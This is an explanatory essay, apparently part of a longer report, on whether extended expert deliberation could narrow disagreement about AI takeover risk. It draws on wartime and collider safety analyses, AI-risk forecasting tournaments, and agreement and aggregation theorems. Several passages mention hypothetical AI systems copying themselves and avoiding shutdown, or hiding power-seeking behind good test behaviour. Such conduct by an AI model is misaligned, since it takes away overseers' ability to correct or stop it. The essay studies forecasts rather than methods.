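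That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. They work at Los Alamos, where calculations with modern computer codes show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely, but the large error must have come from something else, perhaps how they modelled materials under extreme pressure. Bates and Chadwick think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper reports the new results without giving the detailed calculations, so readers have to take a good deal on trust, but the agreement between two laboratories is some evidence for them.

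The test shows that calculations can be badly wrong even when experts in a hard science make them with a lot at stake. The result was nearly twice the top of the designers' range, and they learned of the error only from the explosion. For decades afterwards, many people accepted a neat explanation of the error that nobody seems to have checked properly.

Lithium-7 does provide a small success for reasoning from existing data, though. A paper published on the day of the test gave an estimate of 50 millibarns, a measure of how likely a reaction is, for one route by which lithium-7 produces tritium. In July 1954 a Los Alamos physicist combined theory with mostly existing measurements and estimated 325 for the whole process. An experiment later that year gave about 300, close to the modern value. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because the earlier one covered a single route. But much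 of the information existed before the test, and physicists at Los Alamos combined it only after the test had surprised them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

If an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, that figure holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and split the probability in two:

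P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw, multiplied by the chance that it does. When an argument yields a very small estimate, the second part can easily be larger.

Suppose the group finds an argument that puts the risk of AI takeover at one in a million. The members think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would go back to 35%. Their overall estimate is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 0.35%. That is about 3,500 times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

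| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 0.035% |
| 0.01% | 0.0036% |

The same reasoning applies to an argument that takeover is practically certain, where the chance of a flaw pulls the estimate down.

This makes an estimate of one in a million very hard to justify, but 1% much easier. Starting from 35%, the group could end below 1% if it found an argument with less than about a 2.9% chance of being flawed, or above 99% if the chance was less than about 1.5%. A tenfold change in odds requires less confidence in the argument. An argument that takeover is nearly impossible would lower the estimate to 5% even with a 14% chance of a flaw, and an argument that it is nearly certain would raise it to 84% with about a 25% chance of a flaw. So the formula mostly rules out the kind of confidence that Mangano expressed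 about black holes, and doesn't settle the dispute between Kiely and Lifland.

Ord and colleagues collected rough evidence on how often careful arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

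Long arguments are more likely to contain an error, because every step can fail. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of at least one error 0.3%, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out. If each step had a 1% chance of error, which seems optimistic for claims about future AI systems, the chance of at least one would be 26%.

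However, people who find a flaw in an argument don't always return to the estimate they held before it. The safety case for the American collider relied partly on the Moon and stars having survived cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was very low, below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

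P(X | not A) is therefore hard to estimate, and it probably matters more for AI than for colliders. Outside a few speculative theories, there was little reason to expect a collider to destroy the Earth, so even someone who rejected the safety argument could think a disaster unlikely. Someone who starts at 35% on AI takeover already has reasons to expect it, and those reasons still apply if the reassuring argument fails.

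### What centuries of checking would leave

With 1,000 years, the group could check its argument many times. Suppose each check has an even chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If ten independent checks find no flaw, the chance that there is one falls from 1% to about 0.001%, and the total risk falls from 0.35% to between four and five in a million.

But suppose a tenth of the possible flaws come from assumptions that every member shares, so none of their checks can find them. After the same ten checks, the total is still about 0.036%, roughly 80 times as high as it would be without those shared assumptions. Further checks will hardly reduce it, because repeating a check helps only if the next person might notice something the last one missed.

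Some shared errors depend on facts that nobody has discovered. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues note that he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was unknown at the time. His contemporaries could not have found that mistake by rechecking his arithmetic. Experts can also share an error that they have the means to correct. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years, although anyone with a good microscope could have seen that there are 46.

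By contrast, thinking was enough to reveal the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found. Criticism can also correct how scientists describe a risk. Kent describes a second safety review of the American collider, whose authors wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. They also recalculated their limits, which came out ten times lower. A long deliberation should catch many mistakes like these, especially if some members are assigned to attack the majority's argument, as Ord and colleagues recommend.

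Finding several independent arguments gives more assurance than checking one repeatedly. Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes: they should evaporate, they should keep an electric charge if they don't evaporate, and dense stars have survived. Evaporation and the loss of charge rest on similar quantum principles, which strengthens the case because a dangerous black hole would have to break those principles by not evaporating but follow them by losing its charge. The evidence from stars rests on mostly different physics. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, though they still wanted more work on the chance that the combined case was flawed.

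### How different is AI takeover?

The physicists had settled laws and had measured many of the quantities that mattered. There is no accepted theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, or of how companies and governments will respond to them. The outcome also depends on people, and perhaps AI systems, that can change their plans. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whatever anyone proves about them, but a developer convinced by an argument that AI is safe may take fewer precautions, and one convinced that it is dangerous may take more. Some of the uncertainty may therefore be irreducible.

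The physicists could also make up for missing measurements with worst-case assumptions. LA-602 showed that the air would cool even at the highest plausible reaction rate for nitrogen, so they did not need to know the true rate. Assuming the worst does not settle the question for AI, because the worst plausible assumptions lead to takeover and the best lead to safety. AI forecasters also have no equivalent of cosmic rays, which have been causing collisions like the collider's for billions of years.

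*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk management often has to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. On this view, AI differs from engineering only in degree. That is a good reason to use rough probabilities when a decision can't wait, but little reason to expect more thought to make them precise.

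Bethe worked out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere by isolating one necessary step and showing that it would almost certainly fail. He did not have to forecast the course of the war to do this. Parts of the AI question might be settled the same way. A group could establish what the theorems about power-seeking imply, find out whether a proposed training method would fail even if its assumptions held, or show that some route to takeover needs more energy or computing power than anyone could obtain.

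Lifland's estimate is a product of six steps, so one such result could lower it a lot, even if the result were far less secure than the physics. Suppose the group found an argument that cut the chance that alignment is much harder from 75% to 1%, but thought the argument had a 20% chance of being flawed. The step would then be about 16% and the total about 7%, which is less than a tenfold fall in odds. For the total to reach 5%, the chance of a flaw could be no more than about 13%.

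## What happened when forecasters deliberated about AI risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together forecasters who disagree about AI risk, given them reasons to engage with each other, and recorded their beliefs before and after. Most finished close to where they started, and news explains much of the change that did occur. By contrast, the physicists who feared that a bomb might ignite the air dropped the idea once they had checked the calculation.

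### Four months of persuasion

In the first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics made forecasts between June and October 2022. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, which weakens any reward for accuracy on the questions that matter most here.

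*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of eight in odds. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

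Some readers doubted that this was a fair test, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists several of their complaints. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little. Damien Laird wrote that team members posted less as the months went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he arrived unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

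In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute later scored 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored higher than forecast on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

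This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance. It is a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of takeover, because people can agree that powerful AI is coming and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. In the institute's next project, for example, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the people most worried about AI gave 88%.

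### Eight weeks between opposed groups

That project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran through April and May 2023, partly to answer the complaints about the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

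The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's position. Between calls, they argued on an online forum.

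The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end. The institute's definition of existential catastrophe leaves out many takeovers.

Lifland's definition requires one number for the whole group. The mean of all 22 forecasts fell from about 14% to about 12%, which lowers the odds by roughly a fifth, and the median fell from 3.5% to 2.2%. The starting levels mean little because the organisers recruited equal numbers from each side, but neither change comes near a factor of ten in odds. The full report's subtitle mentioned the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), published later in the journal *Risk Analysis*,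 refers instead to its "limits".

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups kept disagreeing. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. However, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. This argument is close to Soares's complaint about multiplying the steps to catastrophe when one could multiply the steps to safety. A concerned participant called Teshi (all the names are aliases) had made the point during the project, calling the sceptics' approach "default-success" and her own side's "default-failure". So the sceptics had seen the argument, but perhaps did not think it was one of the best.

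### Arguments or news?

Deliberation without new evidence can change a forecast only through argument, but these participants could also read the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to respond to it. Rosenberg and colleagues published the reasons participants gave for each change. In the concerned group, five people kept their forecasts and six lowered them.

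| Start | End | Reason given | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without everyone dying | Argument |
| 60% | 30% | The public and leading figures were taking the risk more seriously | News |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people had reacted more seriously than expected | News |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Our species' record of wiping out its close relatives was less bleak than expected | Probably an old fact, newly learned |
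| 21% | 18% | American and European regulation now seemed fairly likely | Mostly news |
| 4% | 2.4% | None | Unknown |

The fall in the group's median came entirely from news. If the three people who cited reactions to AI had kept their original forecasts, the median would still have been 25%, and the mean would have fallen only from 28.4% to about 27%. But the person who moved from 21% to 18% had also thought harder about regulation, which their original model left out, and a group without access to news could have done that too.

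Discussion persuaded the person who lowered their extinction forecast from 65% to 55%, but it may not have changed their view of takeover. They now gave about 10% to a takeover that did not lead to extinction, which brings their total for takeover back to 65%. The same argument might not have changed the forecast of a group asked about takeover.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. They mostly attributed the changes to reasoning. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. Another answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's steps and multiplied the answers, which gave about a hundredth of their 0.2% forecast. They lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, so they trusted neither figure completely.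 A third raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence (the argument that power helps with almost any goal), but later lowered it below its starting point, partly because new regulation looked likely to slow AI down.

Apart from the typing error, only one person's odds changed by more than a factor of ten over the project. This sceptic began at one in a hundred million. During a call, they guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that, by the averaging rule, their forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and finished at one in a million, a hundredfold rise that had almost no effect on the group's average.

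Participants gave these explanations themselves, and people are not always right about why they changed their minds. But the explanations suggest that argument changed the concerned group's forecasts less than the medians imply, and that it moved the sceptics' forecasts both up and down.

### What would have changed their minds?

Much of the project was spent looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues call these cruxes. They and the participants came up with about 250, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each. The participants spent about an hour on each of four questions.

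For each crux C, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe, U, if it did. Together with their overall forecast p, these numbers determine the probability of catastrophe if C does not happen. The value of information then measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C))

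Here D(q) is the size of a change from p to q:

D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for much more than one from 15% to 15.1%.

In a hypothetical example from the report, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if they did and lower it to 15.7% if they didn't. Using base-10 logarithms, the size of the first change is about 0.0080 and the second about 0.0027, so the question's value of information is about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens would be worth about 0.217, so the answer to this question is worth about 2% as much. The simpler measure of uncertainty used earlier, p(1 − p), gives nearly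 the same share.

By this standard, Alice's question is a good one. The median share for each person's single most informative question was about 5% in the concerned group and about 10% among the sceptics.

A second measure is how far the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts together. The best shared question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair on this question.

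| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% using the geometric mean of the odds. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, so they expect the answer to close about 1.2 points of the original 22.7-point gap. Their figure is slightly lower than the roughly 21.7 points you get by averaging the two gaps directly, probably because they took the percentage reduction from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to the original gap.

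If testers found the abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would hardly change, so the gap between them would widen. They would expect to agree slightly more only because testers probably wouldn't find the abilities, and Yael would then worry less.

People may not be able to predict their own reactions this well. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of how people were responding to the risk. More thought also changed some answers. One question asked whether AI systems would cause two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. When the concerned group considered it for about ten minutes, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%, well above their usual figure. When they spent about an hour on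 it, the median was 17%, below their usual figure, though individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%.

### Theory and demonstrations

The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Blake said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus, another sceptic, had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be quite suspicious of them. They wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous. If testers found the abilities in the shared question, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

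The two groups also disagreed about which claim needed special evidence. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a few decades. The concerned group found it more surprising that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent. One forum commenter suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it needed to explain why the future would break with the past, while those who expected continuity could point to the past itself. Another questioned whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or only this one, in which case it could be special pleading.

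If the sceptics are right to give theory little weight, deliberation without new evidence should move forecasts very little, because it mostly produces more theory. But the sceptics reached that view by argument, and a longer discussion could examine it. For example, a group could collect past forecasts that rested on long chains of reasoning and count how many came true. This would require no new evidence if someone in the group already knew the cases, and the result might matter more than another argument about AI.

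Some of the disagreement was also about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the median sceptic put the probability at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over centuries. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A group deliberating without new evidence might therefore start with much less disagreement if it forecast AI takeover with no deadline than if it forecast existential catastrophe this century.

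### People who changed their minds elsewhere

Individual forecasters sometimes move further than the medians of these groups. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to above 10% at least doubled his odds, but he was reading criticism of his report while AI systems were also improving, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In 2026 a poster on an online forum described moving from 2.76% to 17.42%, about a sevenfold rise in odds, and attributed most of the change to a different method. This is one person's account, not expert evidence, but it illustrates how much a forecast can depend on how someone breaks up the problem. A group cut off from new evidence could still change that breakdown as often as it liked.

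Argument can also change newcomers' minds quickly. At the Harvard event of March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, then raised objections in a discussion of about 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer rose from the 40% to 60% band to the 60% to 80% band. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up at least one band, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band.

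| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The participants who knew the most about the subject changed their estimates the least. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have produced the difference. One possible explanation is that the more knowledgeable participants had already heard the arguments and adjusted to them. Only two self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group's estimates is weak evidence.

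The study has obvious weaknesses. Soares and Kestin wrote it themselves, the audience had chosen to come, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey question also assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Respondents became more confident, and newcomers' confidence rose most. They may have understood the subject better, or an hour with a persuasive speaker may simply have made them surer. A similar event with a good sceptical speaker would help to distinguish these explanations. If newcomers moved as far in the other direction, we could infer little from their shifts about what they would believe after longer thought.

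### From 80 hours to 1,000 years

After the collaboration, people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about what the sceptics' lack of movement means. One superforecaster, who had taken part in the 2022 tournament but not in the collaboration, argued in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that it counts against the concerned group. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so if one fails to persuade careful people with good records after many hours, its supporters should probably trust it less. He thought the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas people who work on AI safety might enjoy believing that the world depends on them. He did not claim that 0.1% was correct, but he would have felt quite differently if the sceptics had all gone up to 1% or 2%.

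Other commenters replied that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. A participant in the collaboration raised a seemingly more important objection, that the organisers had picked these superforecasters for their low estimates of the risk. Failing to persuade them is very different from failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random.

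The first commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the superforecasters in the original tournament were closer to a random selection and had not moved much either. One of the two specialists among the sceptics partly agreed with him, writing that even people chosen for their scepticism might have raised their forecasts by a few points if a closer look had exposed flaws in their reasoning.

Selection probably mattered even more than the commenters said. The sceptics still forecast less than 1% after four months of earlier attempts to persuade them, so the organisers had in effect picked people whom the arguments had failed to move. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI risk and had presumably heard the usual objections for years. Two such groups would probably move less than a mixture of newcomers and experts. The tournament had a fairer sample but gave people much less time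 on AI, so neither project combined a broad group with long, concentrated discussion.

The median sceptic also spent only 80 hours deliberating, whereas Lifland's 1,000 years, at eight hours a day, would be about 36,500 times as long. That difference is too large for sensible extrapolation. If the two medians kept approaching each other at the same proportional rate, measured in the logarithm of the odds, they would be within a factor of two after about four years. If news caused nearly all the movement, they might never meet through deliberation without new evidence.

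More hours of the same activity might not matter much, because the participants mostly explained existing arguments and spent a lot of their time forecasting events up to 2030. They did not spend decades studying theorems about power-seeking or designing ways to align AI systems. Lifland and Kiely were arguing about a group that could find new arguments, while these projects mainly tested how people respond to existing ones. The projects give fairly good evidence that a few dozen hours of honest disagreement will not move experienced people's forecasts far, but only weak evidence about what a group looking for new arguments would discover.

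One of the quick forecasts comes closer to Kiely's case. Participants supposed that by 2030 somebody had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully agreed should work. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 2%, and the sceptics' median did not change. In a group with half its members at each median, the mean would fall from about 12.5% to about 1%, a more than tenfold drop in odds, even though half the members had not changed their forecasts. These were ten-minute answers, and a panel chosen by the concerned side would have judged the solution. Both groups gave such a solution only a 5% chance of appearing by 2030, and nobody asked them how likely it would be given another 1,000 years.

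## Would a larger group and more time bring agreement or extremes?

After eight weeks of argument in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic was still at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. According to a famous theorem, ideal reasoners could not still disagree after such a conversation. Real people break the theorem's assumptions, and how they do so affects whether 100 of them would agree after 1,000 years, and on what.

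### Why ideal reasoners agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same credences and then learn different things. He proved that if their new credences in a claim are common knowledge, the two credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof is short. If it is common knowledge that Ann's credence is 60%, both people know they are in a set of possibilities where Ann would say 60% whichever part of that set her private information picked out. The claim's probability across the whole set must therefore be 60%. If it were also common knowledge that Ben's credence was 30%, that probability would have to be 30% too, which is impossible because Ann and Ben started with the same credences.

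A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows how conversation can bring people to this point. A dealer picks one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random and places it face down. Ann and Ben want to know the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is the 1.

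| Turn | Statement | What the other person can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: 50% | Nothing, because she would say the same about a high card |
| 2 | Ben: 33% | The card is not the 4 |
| 3 | Ann: 50% | The card is low, because with a high card she would now know it was the 3 and say 0% |
| 4 | Ben: 50% | They agree |

Ben learns nothing when Ann first says 50%, but he learns a lot when she repeats it. Each could have worked out the other's figure before either spoke, but they still disagreed because Ben did not know whether Ann knew his.

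In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that people who keep exchanging estimates in this way always agree after a finite number of turns, provided the number of possibilities is finite. Their 2023 paper *Rational Dialogues* describes people who repeat two different figures for any number of turns and then suddenly agree. In another example, two people take turns saying 25%, four times in all, and then both say 75%. So even ideal reasoners could agree for a long time while still learning from each other.

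They can also finish without having pooled what they know. An online review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private. Each puts the chance that the rolls match at one in six, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's figure. But if one says "I rolled a six", the other knows at once whether they match. Such cases are rare, since with slightly uneven dice each person's figure would reveal the roll. The reviewer's more practical point is that people often can't work out what evidence led someone to say 70%. A real group therefore has to exchange facts and arguments as well as numbers.

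### When people start from different assumptions

The theorem assumes that people are honest and coherent, trust each other to be both, and start with the same credences (a common prior). The economist John Harsanyi defended the last assumption, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann admitted that his result might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other often disagree strongly. He did not think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

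Without a common prior, sharing evidence may leave a disagreement in place. At the start of the collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics'. If both sides interpret a piece of evidence in the same way, it multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, and the ratio stays at 333. Evidence that multiplied the odds by ten, for example, would raise the sceptics' median to about 1% and the concerned group's to about 77%.

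An endless supply of such evidence would still bring both sides close to the truth, as long as they agreed about what each observation meant. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even slight doubt about what the observations mean can prevent this. In their simplest model, two people watch the same endless series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. Each is almost sure how often each signal appears in each state. However small the remaining doubt is, it can take a form that leaves both people nearly certain that they will always disagree substantially. Agreement can survive if the probability they give to interpretations falls off very quickly as the interpretations become more unusual, but not if it falls off more slowly.

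One of their examples is a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites would probably treat it as conclusive evidence. If they found it everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. Tests of AI systems could raise the same problem. A long record of good behaviour would reassure someone who, like Carlsmith, hopes that training can prevent power-seeking, but someone who suspects, like Soares, that training only hides it might distrust a spotless record.

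Acemoglu and his co-authors also found that two people's views can stay close for a long time and then separate once they start using finer details of the data. Their model has a constant supply of new observations, which the group would not have. But the group would spend centuries studying finer and finer details of a fixed record, so agreement in year 200 might not last either.

These models treat a person's starting assumptions as fixed. Real people's assumptions often come from earlier reasoning, some of it careless or half-forgotten, and argument can change them. The sceptics and the concerned group might move closer by arguing at length about which past cases to start from, though no theorem guarantees it.

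### How a group can pass all its members

If the members do share a starting point, pooling their information can take the group beyond any member's figure. Suppose two people are both at 35%, and each got there from independent information. Each person's odds are the shared starting odds multiplied by the strength of what she learned. To combine them, we multiply the two sets of odds and divide by the starting odds, so that the starting point counts only once:

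pooled odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / starting odds

A credence of 35% is odds of about 0.54. If both people began at 10% (odds of about 0.11), the pooled odds are about 2.6, or 72%. If they began at 50%, the pooled odds are about 0.29, or 22%.

| Shared starting credence | Two people at 35% | Five people at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 54% | 92% |
| 35% | 35% | 35% |
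| 50% | 22% | 4.3% |

People who started at 10% have each found evidence for takeover, and people who started at 50% have each found evidence against it. Both groups now report 35%, so an outsider who saw only their current estimates could not tell whether to move up or down from there. With five people, the pooled estimate is far from 35% unless they started there, and in the top row it is also extreme.

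Applying the formula to AI takeover requires a probability that everyone would have assigned to it before looking at the particular evidence. People disagree about that probability too, partly because they compare AI takeover with different past cases.

The information also has to be independent. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees the flip should estimate a two in three chance that the coin is two-headed. If two people saw the same flip, their combined estimate should still be two in three, but if they saw separate flips of that coin and both landed heads, it should be four in five.

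Group members would start with some private facts, which all three versions of the rule allow them to share. The effect of those facts on the estimate would depend on how much they overlapped. An AI developer and an expert on military command might know quite different things, while two people who had read the same reports on AI risk would have much less to tell each other.

### Should we push an average towards 0% or 100%?

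Researchers face the same problem when they combine forecasts from people who have not talked to each other. The simplest method is to average them, but Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average does not pool the forecasters' information. In the top row of the table, for example, the average would stay at 35% no matter how many people had independent evidence. Researchers therefore often push the average closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing.

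Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, where p is the average forecast:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

It raises the odds to the power a, so any a above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%. They give two reasons for doing this. First, errors near the ends of the scale fall mostly on one side. When the best available estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be much too low but only slightly too high, so errors pull the average towards 50%. Second, forecasters know they are missing information and keep their forecasts closer to 50% to allow for it, even though other forecasters may have that information.

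Baron and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts of world events from nearly 2,000 people. On 80 questions with two possible answers, the best value of a for the average forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert and 3.08 among the rest. The more expert people presumably felt they were missing less information. Extremizing reduced the average squared error from 0.187 to 0.148 for the more expert people and from 0.196 to 0.139 for the others. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a to fit the same questions. But other work also supports extremizing. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) report that a related method beat several common ones on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts.

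For AI takeover, this correction could easily move the forecast in the wrong direction. With a = 2.43, it would lower an average of 35% to about 18%, although the first two rows of the table imply that the average should rise. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that we should measure extremity from the shared starting point, not from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%.

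They also show that when forecasters share information, the correction should be smaller and may even need to go the other way. People who forecast AI takeover have often read the same few reports and each other's estimates. Suppose 100 of them began at 30% and all moved to 35% after reading the same essay. If we treated their updates as independent, the pooled odds would be more than three billion to one in favour of takeover, when the right answer is still 35%.

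Extremizing is also a mistake when forecasts are already too extreme, and Baron and colleagues found cases where the best a was below 1. It should help less on questions with a lot of irreducible uncertainty, because forecasters have no reason to moderate their forecasts to allow for information that nobody has. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that someone has to choose a, which adds another source of error. Researchers can fit a to past results for elections, but not for AI takeover, which has no past cases.

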